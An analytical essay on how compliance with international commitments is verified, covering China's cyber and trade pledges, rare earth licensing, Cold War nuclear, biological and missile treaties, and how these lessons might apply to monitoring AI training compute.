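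Commercial hacking remains a problem. In 2026, CrowdStrike attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions in the technology sector to China-linked groups. It described their aims as a mix of technology development, intellectual property and intelligence.

### When Washington spoke out

American officials were careful at first. In June 2016, after FireEye's report appeared, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that private security executives and government advisers had told Reuters that China seemed to be keeping its pledge. A senior Obama administration official would say only that the government was "still doing an assessment", according to NDTV. The same official said that the second round of talks had gone well and noted that China had sent senior people even though the American homeland security secretary had pulled out after a mass shooting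 in Orlando. The seniority of China's delegation was easy to observe but revealed little about what Chinese hackers were doing.

On 22 March 2018, two and a half years after the promise, the US Trade Representative formally accused China, having found that it "conducts and supports" intrusions into American companies' networks to steal trade secrets. On 1 November, Attorney General Jeff Sessions accused China directly of breaking the 2015 commitment, saying, "Obviously, that commitment has not been kept." He described it as a promise not to target American companies for economic gain, which is simpler and broader than what the two governments had written. A week later, press reports quoted Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency on a resurgence of hacking over the previous year. Joyce was more cautious about who was responsible, blaming people based in China and "sometimes" the government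 itself.

By then Donald Trump had replaced Obama and, in August 2017, ordered the Office of the United States Trade Representative to look into Chinese technology practices. The United States imposed tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese goods in July and August 2018 and on another $200 billion in September, five weeks before Sessions spoke. The office's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) sets out this sequence. An accusation in 2016 would have put a working dialogue at risk. By 2018 the United States had much less to lose, and a finding of theft helped to justify the tariffs. But hacking had also picked up in 2017, before any of the tariffs, so the trade war doesn't fully explain the accusations. Hacking increased while accusations became less risky, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which change did more to prompt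 them.

The trade office relied on public material, much of which was broader than the promise. In one security firm's survey, 68% of incident responders believed China was the source of the attacks they were seeing, but the survey measured their professional opinion and did not separate commercial theft from other spying. The update also describes Chinese officers recruiting insiders at aerospace companies. Such theft may be just as damaging, but the promise covers only "cyber-enabled" theft, so it applies only if the thief also uses hacking.

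The 2018 indictments contain better evidence of purpose. In October, the Justice Department announced charges against two Chinese intelligence officers, six hackers they allegedly paid, and two agents inside a French aerospace company. One of the insiders reported in a message that "the horse was planted this morning", referring to malware. According to the indictment, which identifies 13 victim companies, the conspirators wanted data on a jet engine for commercial airliners while a Chinese state-owned company was trying to build one. Prosecutors could therefore connect a stolen design to a likely commercial beneficiary, which neither CrowdStrike nor FireEye had been able to do.

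But the hacking in that indictment ran from January 2010 to May 2015, before the promise, so it cannot show that China broke its word, though it does show what Chinese intelligence had been willing to do. Charges in December 2018 against two alleged members of a group known as APT10 bear on the promise more directly, because they cover hacking that continued into 2018. The three-year wait in the aerospace case also suggests a less political reason for late accusations, which is that prosecutors need time to gather evidence they are willing to show in public.

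China's commerce ministry called the American trade investigation "irresponsible" and "not objective" when it opened, and in September 2018 the government published a 71-page paper that dismissed the findings and accused Washington of "trade bullyism". China also raised its own tariffs. Hacking was only one of the four practices that the US trade office had condemned, alongside pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology, unfair licensing rules and state-directed investment. So although Beijing could hope to avoid sanctions in 2015 by promising to stop commercial hacking, by late 2018 even a complete halt would probably not have removed the American tariffs.

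## Purchase promises in the trade deals of 2020 and 2025

In the January 2020 deal that paused the tariff fight, China agreed to raise its purchases of American goods and services by $200 billion over two years. Outsiders could check this promise against public trade data. China bought 57% of the total it had promised, and an economist published that figure within six weeks of the deadline. Almost five years later, Washington had announced no penalty for the shortfall.

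### The terms of Phase One

Donald Trump and Vice Premier Liu He signed the Phase One agreement on 15 January 2020. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) published the text as the *Economic and Trade Agreement*. It requires China to exceed its 2017 purchases by at least $76.7 billion in 2020 and $123.3 billion in 2021.

The two governments agreed to judge compliance by both countries' official trade data, and to consult if the two sets conflicted. Some items were harder to count. The text lists aircraft as "orders and deliveries", but customs officers record a plane only when it arrives, which may be years after the order. Services don't pass through customs, and the target for them included some sales by American banks, insurers and cloud companies operating inside China.

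The text also gave China some ways to excuse a shortfall. Purchases would take place at market prices "based on commercial considerations", so a Chinese importer could comply with that clause by choosing cheaper Brazilian soybeans, even though this would contribute to China missing a purchase target. The United States had to take steps to make its goods available, and China could ask for consultations if it thought American actions were hindering its purchases. If a natural disaster or other unforeseeable event delayed compliance, the two sides only had to consult.

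The two governments would settle disputes themselves, without a court or neutral panel. A government with a complaint would send a written "appeal" to the other government's dispute office, which would have 10 working days to assess it. Officials would have 21 days from receipt to reach a settlement, and their superiors would have until day 45. The US trade representative and a Chinese vice premier would then meet within 30 days of a request. USTR (2020) expected the process to take about 90 days.

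If the talks failed, the complaining government could suspend one of its own obligations or take another "proportionate" measure. The accused government could not retaliate against a measure it considered to be in good faith. If it considered the measure to be in bad faith, its only remedy was to leave the agreement. The complaining government could therefore impose a penalty quickly, but doing so put the whole deal at risk. Appeals were confidential, so the public might never learn that a government had filed one.

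### Counting the purchases

Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, tracked the purchases throughout by comparing the running total in official trade data with the part of the annual target that China should have reached by that date. Mullen reported in the South China Morning Post that purchases of goods from January to May 2021 came to 69% of the target for those months. The shortfall was a warning but not a breach, because the agreement set annual targets and allowed market conditions to affect the timing of purchases within a year.

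The final American data came out in February 2022. The table compares the promised increases with the results, which come from Bown's analysis as reported in *U.S. December trade data reveals massive shortfall in China's 'Phase 1' purchases* (Lawder, 2022). The "full target" is two years of purchases at the 2017 level plus the promised increase.

| Product group | Promised increase, 2020 | Promised increase, 2021 | Share of full two-year target reached |
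|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | $32.9 billion | $44.8 billion | Below 60%, combined with energy |
| Farm goods | $12.5 billion | $19.5 billion | 83% |
| Energy | $18.5 billion | $33.9 billion | Below 60%, combined with manufactured goods |
| Services | $12.8 billion | $25.1 billion | 52% |
| Total | $76.7 billion | $123.3 billion | 57% |

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) puts purchases of all goods at 60% of the amount promised. If farm goods reached 83%, manufactured goods and energy combined must have been below 60%.

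China bought $288.8 billion of the $502.4 billion it had promised, or 57%, according to The Jakarta Post (2022). That was less than the $302.4 billion it would have bought in two years at the 2017 level, so Bown concluded that it had bought none of the promised extra $200 billion. Farm goods were the exception, with purchases rising to roughly $61 billion from a two-year baseline of about $42 billion, around 60% of the promised increase.

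In 2025, USTR instead put the promise at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion, which implies that China met about 59% of its commitment. Even with public data, two careful counts can differ by more than $30 billion on what China had promised, though both show that it fell far short.

### What the two governments said

Trump called the signing of the phase 1 deal a "sea change", according to Fortune (2020). In December 2019, Chinese officials had said that China would import more American farm products in exchange for the gradual removal of US tariffs (CGTN Africa, *China, U.S. agree on text of phase 1 trade deal*). Because Washington emphasized sales and Beijing tariff relief, each could later accuse the other of failing to deliver the part that mattered.

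Joe Biden was president when the final figures appeared. USTR spokesman Adam Hodge told Reuters that American officials had raised the shortfalls for months and that "our patience is wearing thin". Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu said China had been working to implement the deal despite the pandemic, a global recession and disrupted supply chains. Liu's statement doesn't contradict the data, because China could have worked to implement the deal and still bought less than it promised.

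In February 2026, China's commerce ministry said that Beijing had honoured the 2020 agreement despite the pandemic and accused Washington of undermining it with export controls and limits on investment, according to Bloomberg's *China warns US it will respond if trade probe spurs new tariffs*. Public data had shown four years earlier that China missed the agreement's main target by more than $200 billion.

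### Why the count did not settle the blame

The pandemic began to spread around the world within weeks of the signing and clearly hurt services, because Chinese tourists, business travellers and students stopped coming to the United States. But Elegant (2021), in *The centerpiece of Trump’s trade deal with China ‘failed spectacularly’*, reported that the Peterson Institute thought the pandemic was only partly to blame.

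Bown also thought the targets had been unrealistic from the start, and told Fortune in October 2020 that they were "really a campaign promise." China's purchases in 2017 came to about $151 billion, and to meet the targets it would have had to buy 51% more than that in 2020 and 82% more in 2021. It was also starting from below the 2017 level, because its retaliatory tariffs had cut purchases in 2018 and 2019.

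If the targets were impossible, China's failure to meet them is weak evidence of its intentions. Both governments still gained by signing. Trump got a large number to announce in an election year, and Beijing got a pause in tariff increases, so neither had much reason to insist on a smaller, more believable figure.

Beijing may not have tried very hard to keep its promises, either. The Congressional Research Service lists China's search for other suppliers of food and energy as one cause of the shortfall. It adds that China took back shipping containers from American ports before American exporters could refill them, in order to speed up its own exports, and that this may have delayed some sales to China.

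The results by product group don't separate these explanations very well. Farm goods came closest to their target, perhaps because state-owned companies do much of the buying and the government can direct them. But demand for food also holds up better in a pandemic than demand for travel. A comparison with China's purchases from other countries would help. If China had imported more oil from other countries while missing the American energy target, the pandemic would be a poor excuse. Beijing could still say that the other oil was cheaper and cite the clause on commercial considerations.

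In the formula for deterring cheating, the chance of observing the shortfall was close to 100%, but it was unclear whether the Chinese government had caused the shortfall and whether anyone would act on it.

### The truce of October 2025

Trump and Xi Jinping made a second set of trade promises in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) called the result "a massive victory". The Fence Post's *White House releases China trade fact sheet* quotes the soybean terms, under which China would buy at least 12 million tonnes in the last two months of 2025 and at least 25 million in each of the next three years.

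China's commerce ministry was less specific, speaking of a consensus on expanding farm trade, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. When Chinese purchases of US soybeans reached 12 million tonnes, Reuters' *China hits 12 million ton US soybean target pledged in trade truce* (2026) still called the figure a "U.S.-stated pledge". A government that leaves a target out of its own account can still take credit for meeting it, but can deny having agreed to it if it falls short.

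American officials were quick to announce progress. In November 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the purchases were "right on schedule", although American data showed that the state trader COFCO had booked less than 2 million tonnes since late October (TRT World, *China makes rare $300M purchase of US soybeans in new deals*). New orders that week added less than another million tonnes. On 5 December, Bessent wrote that implementation of the whole deal "is going well" (Transport Topics, 2025).

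By 20 January, traders said that China had bought about 12 million tonnes of soybeans. The original deadline had passed, but it had by then been moved to the end of February. Bessent said He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier, had confirmed the total to him, which is odd evidence when independent data were available. The US Department of Agriculture's export figures, which lag behind purchases, showed just over 8 million tonnes as of 8 January, as Gu and Cang noted in *China's soy purchases hit 12 million tons to meet US pledge*.

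The gap shows that even soybeans need an agreed counting rule. A tonne can count when a buyer books it, when it leaves an American port or when it reaches China. Traders expected the 12 million tonnes to ship between December and May, so most would appear in 2026 trade data. If 10 million tonnes arrived that year and also counted towards the 2026 target, China could appear to reach 25 million after buying only 15 million more.

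Responsibility for a soybean shortfall is easier to establish than it was under Phase One, because Beijing can hardly blame the market for missing the target when state companies do all the buying. Reuters reported that two state companies, COFCO and the stockpiler Sinograin, were the only buyers because private companies preferred cheaper beans from Argentina and Brazil. The American Soybean Association complained in *China soybean commitments are critical amid continued tariffs* (Ohio's Country Journal, 2026) that China also kept a 10% retaliatory duty on American soybeans, which limits private imports.

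The 2026 results were still incomplete in early December. When the two governments extended the truce in September, Bessent praised China's soybean purchases but said it was behind on some other farm commitments. These include a promise from the May summit to buy another $17 billion of farm goods a year, with a smaller amount due for the rest of 2026. On 6 November, Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pressed He on farm purchases and minerals. The press quoted no tonnage from them, so it is hard to tell how far behind China was. On 5 November, China's commerce ministry had said China would buy more farm goods only if both sides carried out a planned exchange of tariff cuts, according to The Business Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments*.

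Keeping all these promises would mostly restore lost trade. China recorded no imports of American soybeans for four months starting in September 2025. CSIS's *Latest U.S.-China Agriculture Talks Expand Purchasing Pledges Beyond Soybeans* estimates that full compliance would return US–China farm trade to its pre-2025 level.

### Rare earths and the slow licence

China's other main promise concerned rare earths. China had required export licences for seven of them since April 2025, and it announced broader controls that October.

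The White House said that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls. China would do this by issuing general licences for the benefit of American users and their suppliers (Lowenkron, 2025, *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on US chip companies*). Bessent promised that rare earths would "flow freely as they did before April 4". But China's announcement suspended only the October controls, and only until November 2026 (Geo News, 2025, *China rare earths deal will 'hopefully' be done by Thanksgiving, says Bessent*). China has since extended that pause to 10 January 2027, when the truce that the AI talks depend on also ends.

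China has also suspended, rather than removed, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and in late November 2026 it extended that suspension. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that this was not "an elimination of China's export-control regime" (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). She said that general licensing rules remained, as did a ban on exports to American military users.

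A licensing system lets a government restrict supply without refusing anyone. For example, American companies might apply to import 1,000 tonnes of a metal every month, and Chinese officials might normally take one month to approve each application. If the officials start taking four months in January, no shipments arrive in February, March or April, and then deliveries resume at the usual rate. The companies receive 9,000 tonnes that year instead of 12,000, a fall of 25%, even though the officials approve every application.

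Customs data would show the fall but not the reason for it. The officials might be short of staff, checking whether a buyer supplies the American military, or following instructions to go slowly. Greer's description in October 2026 fits any of these. He said the United States was getting some rare earths, but not at the agreed volume and pace. He also said parts of the Chinese government seemed "quite engaged" in making the deal work and others were "quite bureaucratic", according to The Straits Times' *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance*. Greer may have been right about the bureaucracy, but he was also offering Beijing an excuse two months before the truce was due to expire.

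Deliberate delay would be harder to hide if China reported how many applications it received, how long it took to decide them and how many it refused. If American companies waited 120 days and German companies waited 30 for the same metal, a staff shortage would not explain the difference. A deadline would help even more, because officials who missed it would have to give a reason. The AI incident channel has no published deadline either.

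### What Washington did about the shortfall

Under Phase One's procedure, the United States could have filed a complaint in February 2022 and been free to act by about May. If it did file one, the rules kept it secret. The Biden administration had little to gain from a dispute. Because it had inherited the agreement, it could call the deal a failure without hurting itself, but new tariffs would have raised prices at home. Hodge said the deal had never addressed the core problems with China's state-led economy.

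Greer, then a private lawyer, disagreed. He had helped negotiate Phase One, and in 2022 he argued that a clause projecting further increases through 2025 could support "retrospective enforcement". As trade representative, he opened a Section 301 investigation into China's compliance with the deal on 24 October 2025, days before Trump met Xi in Busan. Section 301 is the American trade law used to impose the 2018 tariffs.

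USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) cites China's "apparent failure to comply" with Phase One commitments on purchases and several other matters, including intellectual property and forced technology transfer. It also calls the agreement "a key success of President Trump's first term". The law firm Baker Botts (2025) pointed out that the notice does not mention the agreement's own dispute procedure. USTR asked the public what tariffs or other restrictions might be appropriate and held a hearing on 16 December. By then the White House had already announced new purchase promises from China.

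USTR had published no known finding from its investigation by early December 2026. The law may give it a reason to wait. If USTR formally determines that China has denied American rights under a trade agreement, it must take "all appropriate and feasible action", subject to the president's direction. USTR can use an open investigation as a threat, but a finding would force Trump either to punish China and endanger the truce or to publicly leave the breach unpunished.

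The investigation became more useful to Washington in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs and Greer said that Section 301 could provide another legal basis for duties. Beijing warned him not to use the investigation as a pretext. In late November, Washington proposed a new 20% tariff on China, but USTR (2026) based it on excess manufacturing capacity, in a set of cases covering 14 economies. China would presumably have faced the same tariff even if it had bought everything it promised in 2020.

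## Nuclear tests, biological weapons and missiles

Anyone with customs data could count soybeans, but checking a Cold War arms agreement usually required evidence from inside a rival's territory. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this in very different ways. In 1963, they banned only the nuclear tests that each could detect from outside the other's borders. In 1972, they signed a ban on biological weapons that gave nobody a right to inspect. In 1987, they banned a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases.

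### Three inspections or seven

An underground nuclear explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so every seismometer should first record a push. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, which sends a push in some directions and a pull in others. If the event is small or far away, background vibration can hide that first movement. In the early 1960s, American seismologists could often detect an event in the Soviet Union and roughly locate it, but they could not always tell whether it was a nuclear test. To find out, inspectors would have had to look on site for disturbed ground or drill for radioactive debris.

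Western and Soviet scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. New American data then suggested that far more Soviet earthquakes resembled small tests than the scientists had assumed. Soviet officials correctly challenged the figures. The US Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the mistake. For part of the negotiations, Washington was therefore demanding inspections based on an inflated estimate.

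The number of inspections came from a rule of thumb of one for every five unidentified events. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), the American negotiator Arthur Dean explained that the Soviet estimate of 60 events a year would mean 12 inspections, while 100 events would mean 20. By that February the American estimate had fallen to 40 or 50, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought intelligence might explain as many as half of those. Under the rule, that would reduce the number of inspections for 50 events from ten to five. Official policy was ten, but Foster thought six would be acceptable. Washington lowered its demand to seven that month, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, while Moscow offered two or three.

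Suppose that 25 unexplained events remain in a year and six of them are secret tests, about as many as a new weapon would need, according to one American estimate. If inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test site, seven inspections have about a 90% chance of catching at least one test, and three have about a 58% chance. If only one event is a secret test, the chances fall to 28% for seven inspections and 12% for three.

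Seismologists could estimate the number of suspicious events, but they had no special knowledge of how high a risk of exposure would deter the Soviet leadership, or how much a few undetected tests would matter. Foster's staff thought the Soviet Union could probably get away with one or a few small tests, but not with a useful series. CIA director John McCone disagreed. In a paper attached to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), he argued that careful planners could hide a useful series by spreading it over several locations. Dean also objected that three inspections a year would really mean one, because Washington would always want to keep some in reserve.

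In *Proving the Negative*, an article on AI verification, Daley (2026) calls both governments' figures political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. That seems right, but both sides also had motives that no figure would have satisfied. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that only energetic testing in all environments could secure nuclear superiority. President Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, so Soviet complaints about espionage had some basis. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His concern illustrates the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

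A misunderstanding over the number of inspections made things worse. In autumn 1962, a Soviet deputy foreign minister reminded Dean of having once spoken of a "small" number. Dean says he replied that he meant nearer eight to ten than two or three. Khrushchev nevertheless believed that Washington would settle for two to four, and he persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed, as Wittner recounts in *Looking Back*. By July 1963 he was refusing any inspections at all, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

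The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed in August therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them. It allowed underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris across a border. Some did, and American officials argued for years about whether the Soviet leaks were violations, but neither side thought the leaks were worth ending the treaty over. Kennedy called the agreement an important step towards reducing tension. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but, as Burr and Montford note, it also helped the superpowers keep developing weapons by making underground tests routine.

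### Measuring at each other's test sites

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Checking compliance meant measuring the size of known explosions rather than telling explosions from earthquakes. The Reagan administration concluded that several Soviet tests had probably broken the limit. Its critics replied that the American formulas for estimating explosion size did not suit Soviet geology. The rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more seismic energy than the rock under the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looks larger from a distance than an equal one in Nevada. Seismologists could correct for the difference, but they needed some Soviet explosions of known size to do it well.

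Washington preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. Instruments record how quickly the cable shortens, which reveals the explosion's power. Moscow wanted to rely on seismic measurements. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both and let each side measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

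They carried out this Joint Verification Experiment in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) called CORRTEX effective and unintrusive. The US government had promoted CORRTEX, so its praise was to be expected, but the two sides then wrote both methods into new verification rules. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed these rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, credit the negotiations with changing attitudes towards Soviet compliance.

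The experiment was easier than the problem negotiators had failed to solve in 1963, because the visitors knew the time and place of each explosion. It could not help them find a secret test somewhere else. But it was much more intrusive. The Soviet government had once refused to let inspectors look at seven suspected earthquakes a year, and now it was allowing Americans to put instruments beside a nuclear bomb. Gorbachev's wish for agreements explains that change better than improved technology does.

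Better technology has not settled the larger argument over a total ban either, because opponents could demand more of monitoring as it improved. Sykes and Evernden (1982) argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* that seismic networks could detect even small secret tests. By the early 2000s, monitors had a high probability of detecting any test above one kiloton, a fifth of the size the Geneva scientists had considered. Yet the US Senate rejected a comprehensive treaty in 1999, and George W. Bush had attacked it as unverifiable.

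### A ban that nobody could check

Governments had failed to agree on inspections for nuclear tests, and biological weapons were even harder to observe. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, make or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It allows research on vaccines and other defences. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and a country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, so it had little to lose if the treaty proved weak.

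The Soviet programme grew after the signing. In the early 1970s, Soviet scientists persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, and in 1974 the government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation for pharmaceuticals and biotechnology. It ran dozens of institutes and factories alongside the army's laboratories, and the programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of the institutes did make vaccines and do ordinary research, which gave the rest a plausible cover. Former officials said they had believed that the United States was secretly continuing its programme too. Because the treaty had no inspections, the United States had no good way to correct that belief.

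In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The United States publicly questioned the cause in March 1980. Soviet officials said people had eaten meat from infected animals, a plausible explanation because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region. Some respected Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the story might be true. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson and colleagues then visited the city and interviewed victims' families. They found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and that animals had died farther along the same line.

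In 1979, even a confirmed leak would not have proved a violation, because the treaty allowed laboratories to keep small amounts of anthrax to test vaccines. Outsiders could not easily tell how much the laboratory had held or why. Western governments had seen the consequences of an accident, but they could not establish its cause, let alone the scale of the programme behind it.

Defectors supplied information that remote observation could not. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, described a large, hidden weapons programme after defecting to Britain in October 1989, but by then the treaty was 17 years old. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and later published a detailed account as Ken Alibek. Both men knew what the work was for and could say which of several innocent-looking factories mattered.

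In 1990 London and Washington raised Pasechnik's information with Gorbachev privately instead of announcing it, at a time when they wanted his help on German reunification and nuclear arms. In January 1991, Soviet officials let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites. The visitors saw equipment for testing aerosols that was hard to explain as vaccine research, but their hosts denied any weapons work. Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop in 1992, and Russia agreed to further visits but never opened its main military laboratories. The United States has continued to accuse Russia of keeping an offensive programme. It is difficult to know how much the private approach achieved, because the Soviet Union collapsed before it could be fully tried.

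### Telling weapons from industry

Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain why some weapons are easier to control. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it between the two uses. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and what they see is more likely to include unrelated secrets if the technology is highly integrated.

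The political scientists coded 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period. These are the codings closest to the agreements discussed here.

| Technology and period | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, 1944–1970 | With difficulty | Low | Talks failed over detection |
| Long-range rockets, 1970–2020 | Easily | Low | Agreements with various checks |
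| Nuclear technology, 1945–2020 | With difficulty | Low | Intrusive inspections |
| Biological weapons, 1953–2020 | With difficulty | Low in the military, high in industry | A ban without a verification system |
| Cruise missiles, 1944–2020 | Easily | High in the military, low in industry | National intelligence or limited inspections |

In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was putting missiles in underground silos and launching larger, specialised rockets into space from well-known sites. American analysts could now tell missiles from space rockets, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute mainly to the changes in the rockets rather than to better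 satellites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on missile limits.

No similar separation took place in biology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who looks inside may learn a company's manufacturing secrets. Talks on adding a verification system to the convention broke down in 2001. According to Daley, ordinary politics also contributed, including disputes over export controls and biodefence. The two variables are better at explaining why Biopreparat made such good cover than why the Soviet leadership wanted the weapons.

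### Inspections under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Because the limit was zero, an inspector who found even one such missile in service would have found a violation.

Each government declared its missiles, launchers and bases. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how the superpowers checked such declarations with satellites, radar and inspections that mostly involved simple measurement. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors first confirmed the declared numbers, then watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side could also make 185 short-notice visits to declared sites: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

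Some inspectors were stationed permanently at missile factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk made an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed, but one of its stages closely resembled part of the banned SS-20. American inspectors at the factory gate measured vehicles large enough to hold an SS-20 and X-rayed some of the missiles inside. Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah. By mid-1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, so governments that called the treaty a success had good evidence.

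The treaty set no end date for the ban but allowed inspections for only 13 years, until 2001. Even if inspections had continued, they might not have caught a new missile, because the short-notice visits covered only declared sites and excluded missile factories.

### From a suspicious test to the end of the treaty

American officials say that Russia began flight-testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. They say it exploited a treaty exception that let a country test a cruise missile to any range from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy the missile only on ships or aircraft. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia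 develop a missile that the treaty banned.

A cruise missile is clearly not a civilian product, but a permitted naval missile and a forbidden land-based one can be almost identical. To tell which it was, an observer had to know where Russia intended to put the missile. Vaynman and Volpe's variables don't capture this problem.

According to press reports at the time, American officials considered the tests a compliance concern by the end of 2011 and raised them privately with Moscow in May 2013. The State Department publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014, six years after the first reported test, without naming the missile. An American general said in March 2017 that Russia had deployed the missile, and officials named it late that year. NATO's members jointly backed the accusation in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

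Part of the six-year delay was innocent, because analysts needed to see both kinds of test before they could connect them. Intelligence agencies also had to protect their methods. Russia kept asking for details, and a full answer would have revealed what the Americans could track, much as it would have in the 1980s dispute over encrypted missile tests.

Republicans in Congress suspected a political motive. The Senate had approved a new strategic arms treaty with Russia in December 2010, and an accusation before the vote might have led senators to reject it. The vote can't have been the motive if officials reached their conclusion only at the end of 2011, but Obama was still seeking further nuclear cuts in 2013 and had a reason to prefer private talks. By July 2014 Russia had annexed Crimea and was under American sanctions, so there was much less cooperation to protect. The evidence had also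 grown by then, and the dates alone can't show whether that mattered more than the decline in relations.

Russia first denied that the 9M729 missile existed, then acknowledged it but said it could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia showed a launcher and a missile container to journalists and foreign military attachés. The United States did not attend, and seeing a container could not have shown anyone how far the missile could fly. Ukrainian officials said in 2025 that Russia had fired 9M729s at their country, and that one flew more than 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, Russia's claim about the missile's range was false.

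Denying the violation probably served Moscow better than openly leaving the INF Treaty. Putin had complained since 2007 that other countries near Russia could have missiles that Russia could not, so he had a reason to leave. But if Russia had withdrawn, the United States could have lawfully put similar missiles in Europe at once, and European governments would have blamed Moscow. By denying the violation, Russia kept the limit on American missiles while it built its own. It also accused the United States of violations, chiefly over missile-defence launchers in Romania that Moscow said could fire cruise missiles. Washington denied this, but the charge helped Moscow because outsiders could not easily judge it.

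After the accusation, the United States spent five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance and keep American allies united. When it left the treaty, it was free to build the banned missiles again, and it tested one 16 days later. In Fred Iklé's terms, the withdrawal was a restorative measure, because it ended the American disadvantage without taking away what Russia had gained. It may not have been purely a response to Russia, since Trump also pointed out that the treaty did not bind China.

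### Where AI computing fits

Daley considers an agreement under which Washington and Beijing would declare large AI training runs in advance and let monitors check them. It would aim to give each side warning, not to stop development. Like the seismologists of 1963, the monitors would have to decide which ambiguous signs to investigate further, and somebody would have to decide what chance of missing a violation is acceptable.

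Opponents could also reuse a tactic from the test-ban debate, when critics warned that the Soviet Union might muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. The physics was sound, but the scheme depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and about hiding the construction. Daley expects similar warnings about developers splitting a training run among several companies or countries. Some would expose real weaknesses, and others would be attempts to kill an agreement by demanding perfect detection.

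The comparison with nuclear testing fails in two ways. Other countries can detect the seismic waves from a test without the tester's cooperation, whereas records of what a chip has computed stay in the data centre unless the owner releases them. A limit set in kilotons also always allows the same size of explosion, but a limit on computing allows more capable models as training methods become more efficient. A training run below the agreed limit may eventually produce the kind of model that the limit was meant to cover.

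Biotechnology is the more worrying comparison. One cluster of chips can serve a chatbot, hospital research and military planning, just as one fermenter can serve several purposes. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study, but they expected most of the technologies they excluded to be both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, the combination they consider worst for arms control. Daley is somewhat more hopeful, because large training runs need thousands of advanced chips, a lot of power and a concentrated supply chain. A secret fermenter needs none of these. This advantage for verification will shrink if developers learn to get dangerous capabilities from much smaller clusters, or without a new training run.

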